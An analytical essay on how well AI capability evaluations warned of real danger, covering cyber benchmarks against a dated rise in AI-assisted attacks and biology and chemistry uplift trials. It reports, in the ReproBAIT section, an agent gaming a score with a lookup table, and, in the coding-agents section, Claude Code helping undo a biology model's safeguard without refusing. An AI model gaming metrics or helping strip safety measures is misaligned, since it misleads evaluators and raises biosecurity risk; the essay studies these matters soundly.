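Tests for hacking are the easiest capability tests to check against events, because attackers now use AI often enough for a government agency to date the increase. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed all three of the company's cyber canary thresholds in February, which gives about seven months of warning. Other reasonable dates for when the alarm and the danger began give anywhere from no warning to eleven months.

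| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 solves 35.9% of the Cybench puzzles with ten attempts at each |
| October 2025 | Anthropic reports 76.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and warns of an "inflection point" |
| December 2025 | OpenAI begins planning as though each new model could reach its High level |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex passes all three canary thresholds |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, which scores 100% on Cybench |
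| May 2026 | Anthropic publishes Mythos Preview's results on new, harder exploit tests |
| September 2026 | AI-assisted attacks begin to rise markedly, by the NCSC's dating |
| December 2026 | The UK AI Security Institute reports that two OpenAI models can break into its hardest test network |

### The early signals

The top Claude score on Cybench more than doubled in 2025, until the benchmark could no longer measure further progress. Anthropic saw other signs of rapid progress that October. In a test on open-source projects, Sonnet 4.5 found previously unknown flaws in 5% of the projects with one attempt and in over 33% with 30 attempts. Thirty attempts at one task cost about $45, a small sum for a serious attacker. Anthropic wrote that progress from there could become quite fast.

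OpenAI's scores on professional-level hacking puzzles had also jumped with three coding models in a row, the last of them GPT-5.2-Codex. In December OpenAI wrote that it expected later models to keep improving this way, and that it would plan and test as though each one could reach High. This was probably the most useful warning in the sequence, because OpenAI acted on the trend in scores without waiting for a model to reach High.

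### How firm was the February alarm?

The warning about GPT-5.3-Codex could easily have come a little earlier or later. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on CVE-Bench, the consistency test. OpenAI ran 34 of the test's 40 tasks three times each, for a total of 102 attempts, and the two models' scores differ by only about three attempts.

The gap was wider on Cyber Range, where a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 tries. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an older model, had passed nine, so scores on this test don't always rise with each new model.

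Irregular, a security company, tested the models separately. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of its attempts at simulated network attacks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general model that OpenAI had not treated as High for cyber. GPT-5.3-Codex scored the lowest of the three on finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular ran the older models with different software, so the comparison is rough, but nothing in these results explains why OpenAI treated a model as High in February and not in December.

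GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every task in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks that require planning under realistic constraints. Among newer models, Opus 4.8 solved 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. So GPT-5.3-Codex probably couldn't automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is harder to judge in hindsight whether its skill at finding and exploiting flaws qualified it as High.

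The canary threshold gave early warning, as it was meant to. GPT-5.3-Codex, which triggered it in February, was probably less capable than the alarm suggested, but six months later OpenAI could not rule out even the Critical level for Astra.

### Seven months from what to what?

The lead time depends first on which event counts as the warning. OpenAI changed its planning in December 2025, about eight and a half months before the start of September 2026. Anthropic published its "inflection point" post eleven months before September and announced Mythos Preview five months before.

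It is even less clear when the danger arrived. Before October 2025, Anthropic had uncovered the data-extortion scheme and found Claude being used for espionage against telecommunications companies. If those cases count, the danger arrived before OpenAI's alarm. If it arrived only when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the lead time from February is five months.

September is a better date for a general rise, but the rise is described only as "marked", without a figure, and the NCSC depends on organizations noticing attacks and reporting them. The attack software that criminals now use is easy to detect, but stealthier attacks could have started earlier without showing up in the reports.

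The reported attacks also differ greatly from the danger that OpenAI's threshold describes, which is breaking into hardened targets. According to Martin, the NCSC found that attackers were using software designed for authorized security testing, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. Such attacks can still do serious damage, and the most widely noticed of these tools was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

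The announcement of Mythos Preview had raised a different fear, that attackers would exploit newly discovered flaws on a huge scale. By early November, software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026). The lead time between Mythos Preview and that danger was already close to seven months and still growing.

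Part of the delay may be due to the warning. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. If acting on a warning delays the attacks, the measured lead time will be longer than it would have been with no response, though nobody can tell from a single case by how much.

### The part that open models played

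Most attackers can't rely on the newest closed model for a crime, because the developer may refuse the request or ban the account. The NCSC reported that attackers had been using either cheap open models, which anyone can download and modify, or closed models through illegally resold access. The lead time therefore includes the time open models take to catch up.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released that February, including GPT-5.3-Codex. The seven months between OpenAI's warning about GPT-5.3-Codex and the rise in attacks would then consist of four months for an open model to match it and three more before attacks rose.

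The neat fit may be a coincidence, since the NCSC did not say which models the attackers were using. Longer simulated attacks also gave a different result. In those, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. If these longer tests are the better guide to real break-ins, closed models already had the relevant ability more than two months before OpenAI's alarm. The alarm would then have come late, and defenders would have had time to prepare because open models were slow to catch up.

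That lag is also shrinking. It was four to seven months in the institute's latest tests, down from six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. Resold access to a closed model removes the lag.

### What the tests missed in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the available tests gave little sign that it was unusual. On CyberGym it scored 83.1%, against 81.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference The Decoder described as within the margin of error. In May, the essay *How good is Mythos?* pooled the public cyber results and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the previous trend.

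CyberGym could not have distinguished models that can only crash a program from models that can take control of it, which was the difference that mattered. It gives a model descriptions of 1,507 known flaws in real software, and for each one the model has to produce an input that crashes the program. A crash proves that the flaw is there, but an attacker usually wants to take control, which is much harder. Epoch AI also suspects that the best models have essentially saturated CyberGym. It judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, and noted that leading models can cause a crash in at least 95% of cases if crashes from other flaws count.

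Two newer tests measure what a model can do after a program crashes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Mythos Preview's results on both.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the component that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the repair, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Software checks for 16 separate abilities, grouped into five levels. The top level is full code execution, which means the attacker can run any code inside the V8 process. Mythos Preview reached it on 21 of the 41 flaws. Only one other model reached it, on two flaws, and it did so with its developer's private scaffold rather than the standard setup.

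ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and various open-source projects. Each attempt lasts up to two hours, with some of the usual protections switched off. Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks by exploiting the intended flaw, about ten times as many as Opus 4.6, which solved 15. If successes through other flaws count too, the figures are 226 and 36, or about six times as many. Epoch AI reports that the test's creators think only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution. At the middle of that range, Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be about 27% of the tasks that were possible.

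Every model in the ExploitBench comparison could trigger the flaws, which is roughly as far as CyberGym goes. The models differed only at the higher levels, where Claude models before Opus 4.6 made no progress, Opus 4.6 made some, and only Mythos Preview could reliably get past V8's main protective barrier. If ExploitBench had existed in February, testers could have seen Opus 4.6 start to do something its predecessors could not, two months before Mythos Preview. But Cheng and colleagues wrote that no public exploit test was hard enough when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and they published their results more than six weeks after the announcement.

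A second problem was that some testers had an early version of Mythos Preview. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, this version completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also completed it in three. The early Mythos Preview never completed a harder test, "Cooling Tower". A newer version later completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three. Some of the apparent tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 therefore came from testing a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners received.

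### How big was the jump?

With the new tests included, Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The essay from May had put even the optimistic end of its range for Mythos Preview at 2.6 months. The two analyses hardly overlap, mostly because they used different tests and different versions of the model.

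Epoch AI's estimate is the better one for exploit writing, because a saturated test can't show even a large lead. The estimate still relies heavily on a few new tests. Anthropic ran its own models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, though ExploitBench's creators checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. Whether Anthropic trained for the jump and whether it had commercial reasons to emphasize it are separate questions.

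The seven-month figure applies mainly to exploiting flaws that testers have already identified. Epoch AI could not tell how much Mythos Preview had added to the ability to find flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the increase could have come from people searching harder. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several other AI scanners, so earlier models may have found most of the flaws.

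To compare Mythos Preview directly with an older model, evaluators would give both the same code and budget, then count the real flaws each found and the hours people spent checking the results. Those hours matter because Mythos Preview's clearest advantage in discovering flaws seems to be that fewer of its reports are wrong. When Epoch AI wrote, no unsaturated public test measured skill at discovery, even though NCSC officials now worry about attackers finding long-neglected weaknesses in bulk.

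### How quickly a margin disappears

The UK AI Security Institute tracks cyber progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short hacking tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

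A doubling time can be turned into a lead time. Suppose an alarm goes off when models can complete tasks of length $H_{\text{alarm}}$, and the danger begins at a longer length, $H_{\text{danger}}$. If $T$ is the doubling time, then

$$\text{lead time} = T \times \log_2\left(\frac{H_{\text{danger}}}{H_{\text{alarm}}}\right)$$

If the alarm is set at two-hour tasks and the danger begins at eight-hour tasks, task length has to double twice. That takes 16 months at the November rate and about nine at the February rate. A developer that had set this alarm in November would have lost almost seven months of expected warning by February, even with the same test and threshold.

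Sudden jumps are a bigger problem. If one release brings seven months of progress, as Mythos Preview seems to have done in exploit writing, nine months of warning shrinks to a little over two. The formula also leaves out the time between finishing a model and testing it, and a developer that tests only every three months could lose most of the remaining warning.

The result also depends on the unit of measurement. In another test, Cheng and colleagues had models steal simulated money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total taken by successive Claude models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, so two doublings would take about six weeks. A few large contracts heavily influence that total, so it would be a poor basis for planning. Task length may be a poor basis too, because nobody knows whether real danger grows in proportion to it.

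Task lengths are now hard to measure as well. The longest task in the institute's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set can't be used to measure its upper limit. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend, and the institute did not know in May whether they marked a faster trend or a one-time jump. When the institute removed the token limit, the models succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate a task length.

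### Ability is not risk

The strongest general criticism of these tests is that they don't account for how attackers behave. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A hacking test identifies a hazard and gives part of the estimate of harm. Attackers will use a model's hacking ability only if it makes their work cheaper, lets them reach more victims, requires less expertise or helps them avoid detection.

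Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, is their best example. Language models write convincing emails, and many people expected phishing to surge after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. Another count rose gradually until March 2023, then dropped suddenly when a provider of free web addresses shut down. The supply of web addresses apparently limited criminals more than the work of writing emails did. A test of how well models write phishing emails would have measured that ability correctly but overestimated the danger.

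The attacks of 2026 turned out differently, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda's conditions help explain why. The NCSC found that AI attack software worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. It was also widely available. It did not help attackers avoid detection, but its other advantages were apparently enough. An analyst who had considered cost and ease of use as well as ability would probably have expected attacks on many poorly defended organizations before attacks on a few well-defended ones.

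In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, NCSC analysts judged it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of governments and criminals the means to break into computers. Their forecast gave no precise date, but it described the attacks of autumn 2026 better than OpenAI's definition of High did.

Critics are right that test scores can't predict when attacks will start or how much damage they will do. The scores are still useful, because attackers can't use an ability that models lack, and the tests did show models gaining it. Testers could also measure some of the conditions that scores leave out, and the UK AI Security Institute has begun to do so by publishing costs. A full run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Attacks may come sooner if models score higher at the same price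 or reach the same score at a lower price, but the usual charts show only the first change.

### From no successes to twelve out of twelve

The institute warned in April that undefended networks would soon be too easy a test to tell the best models apart. It has since built harder networks in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed in every attempt.

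GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-run company. But it is the closest published test of whether a model can automate whole attacks of the kind in OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model with that ability was on the market, with safeguards in place, about seven months after the canary alarm.

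Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". A count of completed attacks gives no warning of a change like this, because it stays at zero until a model can complete a whole attack. Partial progress can give some warning. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it averaged 16 of the 32 steps and reached 28 in its best attempt. Anyone tracking the number of steps completed could have expected a model to finish fairly soon, and Mythos Preview did so two months after Opus 4.6 came out.

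## Do biology and chemistry tests warn better because uplift is not for sale?

The NCSC's reports let us compare hacking alarms with a dated rise in attacks. For biology, the closest substitute is a laboratory trial that measures how much a model helps people. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were starting to treat new models as possibly dangerous in biology. The largest laboratory trial so far, held that same summer, found no significant benefit from leading models, so the biology alarm was early too. Biology tests have advantages over hacking tests, but their alarm has been on ever since and provides little information about later models.

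### What the tests ask

OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex four biology tests. One, written with Gryphon Scientific, is a set of multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually get only by doing the work or asking somebody who has. The other three are about working out why an experiment failed, and OpenAI compares the model's results on them with experts' scores.

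| Test | Task | Expert scores | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Diagnose a failed virology experiment, sometimes from images | Median 22.1% | Unpublished |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Correct a serious error that somebody has put into a published protocol | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Adapted from a public dataset |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find a realistic mistake in a procedure that isn't available online | 80th percentile 36.4% | Unpublished |

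The virology score looks low partly because of how the test is marked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) explains that in tests of this kind, the solver has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. An expert who judges 75% of statements correctly would get a five-statement question completely right only about 24% of the time. An expert who judges 90% correctly would do so 59% of the time. A moderate gain in knowledge can therefore raise the score sharply, so a model that doubles the experts' score doesn't necessarily know twice as much virology.

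OpenAI uses a score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench as an indicative threshold. Only about a fifth of the experts scored higher. Because just 12 experts took the test, the threshold depends on the scores of the best two or three.

### The case for cleaner scores

Three of the four tests use unpublished questions, so models are unlikely to have memorized the answers as they did with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI turned off web browsing for ProtocolQA. It also had little commercial reason to train a coding agent toward any of these tests.

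The results fit this account. GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than its predecessor at command-line work but not at biology, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex was still the best model on virology. If the virology score had jumped instead, practice on the test would have been a very unlikely reason, so the jump would have been strong evidence of a real gain.

But GPT-5.3-Codex also barely improved on two of OpenAI's three hacking tests, even though the company had trained it directly to find flaws. So a flat score doesn't show that a developer left an ability alone. The ability may have stayed the same, or the test may be too coarse to show a change.

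### An alarm that stays on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, dated July 17, 2025, says the company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

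OpenAI then treated the GPT-5 series models as High too, including GPT-5.3-Codex. This is a reasonable safety policy, because a new model is unlikely to be much less capable in biology than the last one. But a High label has almost no warning value when one release after another gets it.

A useful warning would now have to come from a higher threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published 16 months after the ChatGPT agent decision, has separate sections for tests of High and Critical biological capability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights some newer tests that go beyond troubleshooting. In one, the model predicts whether experiments will support a hypothesis, and its answers are checked against 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. In another, it works through a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms.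 These tests are harder to saturate than a quiz, but OpenAI calls them exploratory, and each prediction makes up almost 5% of the first test.

SecureBio's outside evaluation of the same model, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in biology. This finding is more informative than another High label because it compares the model with earlier ones.

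Developers are also starting to advertise biology scores. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* includes a section on how GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks are not weapons work, but a developer that competes on them will probably also improve some of the skills that the danger tests measure.

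### When a model refuses to answer

Models sometimes refuse biology questions or deliberately limit their answers. On the tacit-knowledge test, GPT-5.2 Thinking did this 30% of the time, GPT-5.3-Codex 8.3% and GPT-5.2-Codex 0.1%. OpenAI says this explains an apparent dip in GPT-5.2 Thinking's published score. When the company judges whether a model has reached a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, so the score it uses can be much higher than the one it publishes.

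Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right. Then

$$\text{refusals as failures} = a(1-r), \qquad \text{refusals as successes} = a(1-r) + r$$

If *a* is 60% and *r* is 30%, the two scores are 42% and 72%. If the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, its real score is 60%.

OpenAI's method is safe for a single decision because it can't make a model look weaker than it is, but it works less well for following a trend. Suppose the next model also gets 60% right but never refuses. Its score rises 18 points if refusals count as failures and falls 12 if they count as successes, although the two models are equally capable. On OpenAI's other three biology tests, refusals stayed below 4% for all the models it compared, so how they are counted matters much less there.

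The better solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, along with several others built on the same model. An early version with only its outer filters turned off rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. A model can therefore go from rarely refusing to always refusing in a few weeks with no change in its knowledge.

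### What written tests leave out

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biology tests of eight AI companies. Closed-ended questions with automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had largely saturated two of the three most common public question sets, but not SecureBio's virology test. They concluded that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is very hard to interpret.

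Even a written test that nobody trains toward can give many false alarms, because someone who has the answers still needs manual skill, equipment and materials to make a biological weapon. Ho and Berg wrote that the companies' tests barely covered these, though they doubted that manual skill matters as much as some skeptics believe.

The companies had also published too little for outsiders to judge many of the remaining tests. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight had released nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. Anthropic had published more than the others, but one of its thresholds made no obvious sense. In a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, it set the level of concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so participants with the model would have had to score 125%. That would be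 possible if the scale went above 100%, but Anthropic didn't publish the range.

Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards, because the tests could not rule out the danger. A precautionary decision needs less evidence than a claim that the danger is real.

### Putting people to the test

An uplift trial gives some people a model and others ordinary tools, then compares the two groups. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting the result as a ratio:

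$$U = \frac{\text{performance with the model}}{\text{performance without it}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no uplift. The table combines figures from Vaccaro and colleagues, from a similar review called *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), and from the trials themselves. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

| Trial | Participants | Task | Comparison | Result |
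|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Number not given | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Internet only | *U* = 2.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Number not given | Virus reconstruction | People without the model | *U* = 1.97 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | Control group | No evidence of uplift |
| Pilot laboratory trial, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | Five people in each group | Trend in favor of AI, too few people to be sure |
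| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Eight sets of written and coding tasks | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Reflection, Beam model, 2026 | A small group of novices | Written plan to reconstruct a virus | Kimi K3, another model | Not statistically significant |

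The ratios for written plans are unstable. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, Vaccaro and colleagues list a significant uplift of 2.1 from the model's own system card and an insignificant 1.5 from the next system card. That difference is larger than the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 in the later trial. A ratio also rises if the comparison group does badly, so a small change from one model to the next shouldn't count for much.

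In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, did longer coding tasks, mostly one each. People with AI beat experts on three of the four tests where expert scores existed. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the result doesn't show that the novices were as capable as the experts. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

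In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a real, fully equipped laboratory with models of about the same generation. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instruction in how to do the work. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

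Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even ten successes with AI, twice as many as in the other group, would not have been statistically significant. But the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial rules out a fivefold uplift, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern.

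There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis across all tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Together, the two trials show how much a written test can overstate practical help. Mid-2025 models made novices about four times as accurate on written tests but did not clearly affect whether they finished the laboratory work.

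### Was it the hands or the advice?

Many people took the laboratory result as proof that manual skill is a strong barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on the step of choosing the right materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so most people seemed to fail at the practical work.

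According to the notebooks, however, many participants had requested several options and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the practical part from 21% to as much as 41%. They were probably more careful or more able than the rest, so better advice for everybody might not bring the rate that high. Still, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

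Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports both sides. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided. But five people succeeded without AI, which is worrying if many people might try.

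The trial may overstate the danger because an attacker would have to find a laboratory. It may also understate it, because an attacker might be more determined and have more than eight weeks. A laboratory trial measures risk only indirectly, but it comes much closer than a quiz, and it can show whether models fall short in helping people plan experiments or carry them out.

Running an uplift trial is also slow. Hong and colleagues finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores translate into uplift, and running new trials only when the estimate gets close to a danger level. This would help a lot if it worked, but there are too few comparable trials to make such estimates with any confidence.

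Reflection's trial points to another difficulty, choosing what to compare a model with. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already available, so it compared Beam with Kimi K3 and not with the internet. This comparison can show no added risk even if both models help a great deal. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

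### The route through coding agents

Several of these trials suggest that the people using the models are part of the bottleneck. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat novices using them. A coding agent can remove some of that bottleneck by doing much of the computer work itself.

Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish between chatbots, which spread existing knowledge to novices, and specialized biology models, which help experts design new things. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a GovAI post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, argues that coding agents make this distinction less clear. Agents can already run some biological design software for people who couldn't use it themselves. They could also help remove the software's safeguards or build new tools.

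One of the three authors, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, tried the second of these. Over a weekend and for about $760, she used Anthropic's Claude Code to partly undo a safety measure in an open biology model. Claude Code never refused. The model's improvement on data it hadn't seen was not statistically significant, and there was no comparison group. The authors think the actual risk is low because better public models exist. The experiment is mainly evidence that a safeguard won't last if it relies on coding being difficult.

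*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can rebuild such tools. Each agent got a published description, training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor. The best agents matched or beat selected functions of two of the three tools, at an average cost of less than $20 per attempt. None clearly reproduced the third and most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well on that one only by returning known structures from a lookup table. *ReproBAIT* also notes that the agents were optimizing for a single measure, so a higher score than the original's doesn't mean a better tool.

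AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers limit access to their tools partly to prevent misuse, and that these limits protect less if an agent can rebuild the tool from a paper.

This weakens the premise that biological uplift is only a by-product of general progress. Some of it may come through coding, which developers work on harder than almost anything else. A troubleshooting quiz would not measure uplift from coding, so an upgrade like GPT-5.3-Codex could increase that uplift, and the risk it brings, without changing any biology score.

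Good code can't replace missing data, though. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while its data cost about $12 billion to collect. If data is also the main obstacle to building harmful tools, better coding agents will add less danger than one would expect from their scores. Righetti and colleagues also found that developers test whether models can give biological advice or operate biology tools, but don't appear to test systematically whether models can modify or build those tools. One test in the GPT-6.2 card, which asks the model to develop new methods in computational biology, comes fairly close to such a test.

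### How little there is on chemistry

Very little of this evidence concerns chemical weapons. The clearest public test is the chemistry part of the WMDP quiz, which has 408 questions. *BioTIER* (2026), a study of how models refuse risky biology requests, mentions that RAND researchers have tested models on chemical knowledge and found substantial expertise. Both test knowledge, not whether somebody could do the practical work.

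Human trials are even scarcer. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only two include chemistry. Anthropic had 30 people answer questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Meta had people plan chemical or biological attacks. Both reported no significant uplift, and neither published the data. Because both trials mixed chemistry with other fields, they wouldn't reveal uplift in chemistry alone.

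In OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for the life sciences, all eight tests in the combined "Biological and Chemical" category were still biology tests. The addendum has a section on medicinal chemistry, but lists it under beneficial capabilities. Developers and governments may know more than they publish. For example, AISI has a team for chemical and biological risks that shares its findings directly with AI companies and officials.

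Because OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together, chemistry gets the same safeguards as biology, which is probably sensible given how little outsiders can check. But a High rating based on virology questions also covers nerve agents. If a new model became much better at chemistry alone, the rating would stay at High, where it has been since 2025.

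## What changes when biology itself becomes a product?

OpenAI's High rating for biology has stayed the same since 2025, but the company's business has changed. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model it made for biology and drug discovery. The argument's second premise is that models get better at helping with biological weapons only as a by-product, because nobody trains them for it. OpenAI doesn't sell help with weapons, but it now deliberately trains for and sells several closely related skills.

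### Who is buying?

Drug companies were working with OpenAI well before GPT-Rosalind. According to R&D World, a trade publication, OpenAI partnered with Eli Lilly on antimicrobials in 2024 and made a separate agreement with Sanofi and Formation Bio on drug development tools. OpenAI's rivals had also entered the market. Google gave selected scientists access to its AI co-scientist in February 2025, and Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences that October. Both were general models with scientific tools attached. GPT-Rosalind appeared to differ because OpenAI had trained it on common biology workflows, as Ars Technica pointed out in *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026).

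In *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers. It initially limited access to vetted companies and institutions in the United States. On May 29, it announced access for biodefense developers and US government partners in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. With a June update, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI opened the program to other countries and added the drug company Novo Nordisk. The model left preview in September, and in October its public price was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. That month OpenAI also bought Orchestra Bio, whose software helps companies coordinate drug development.

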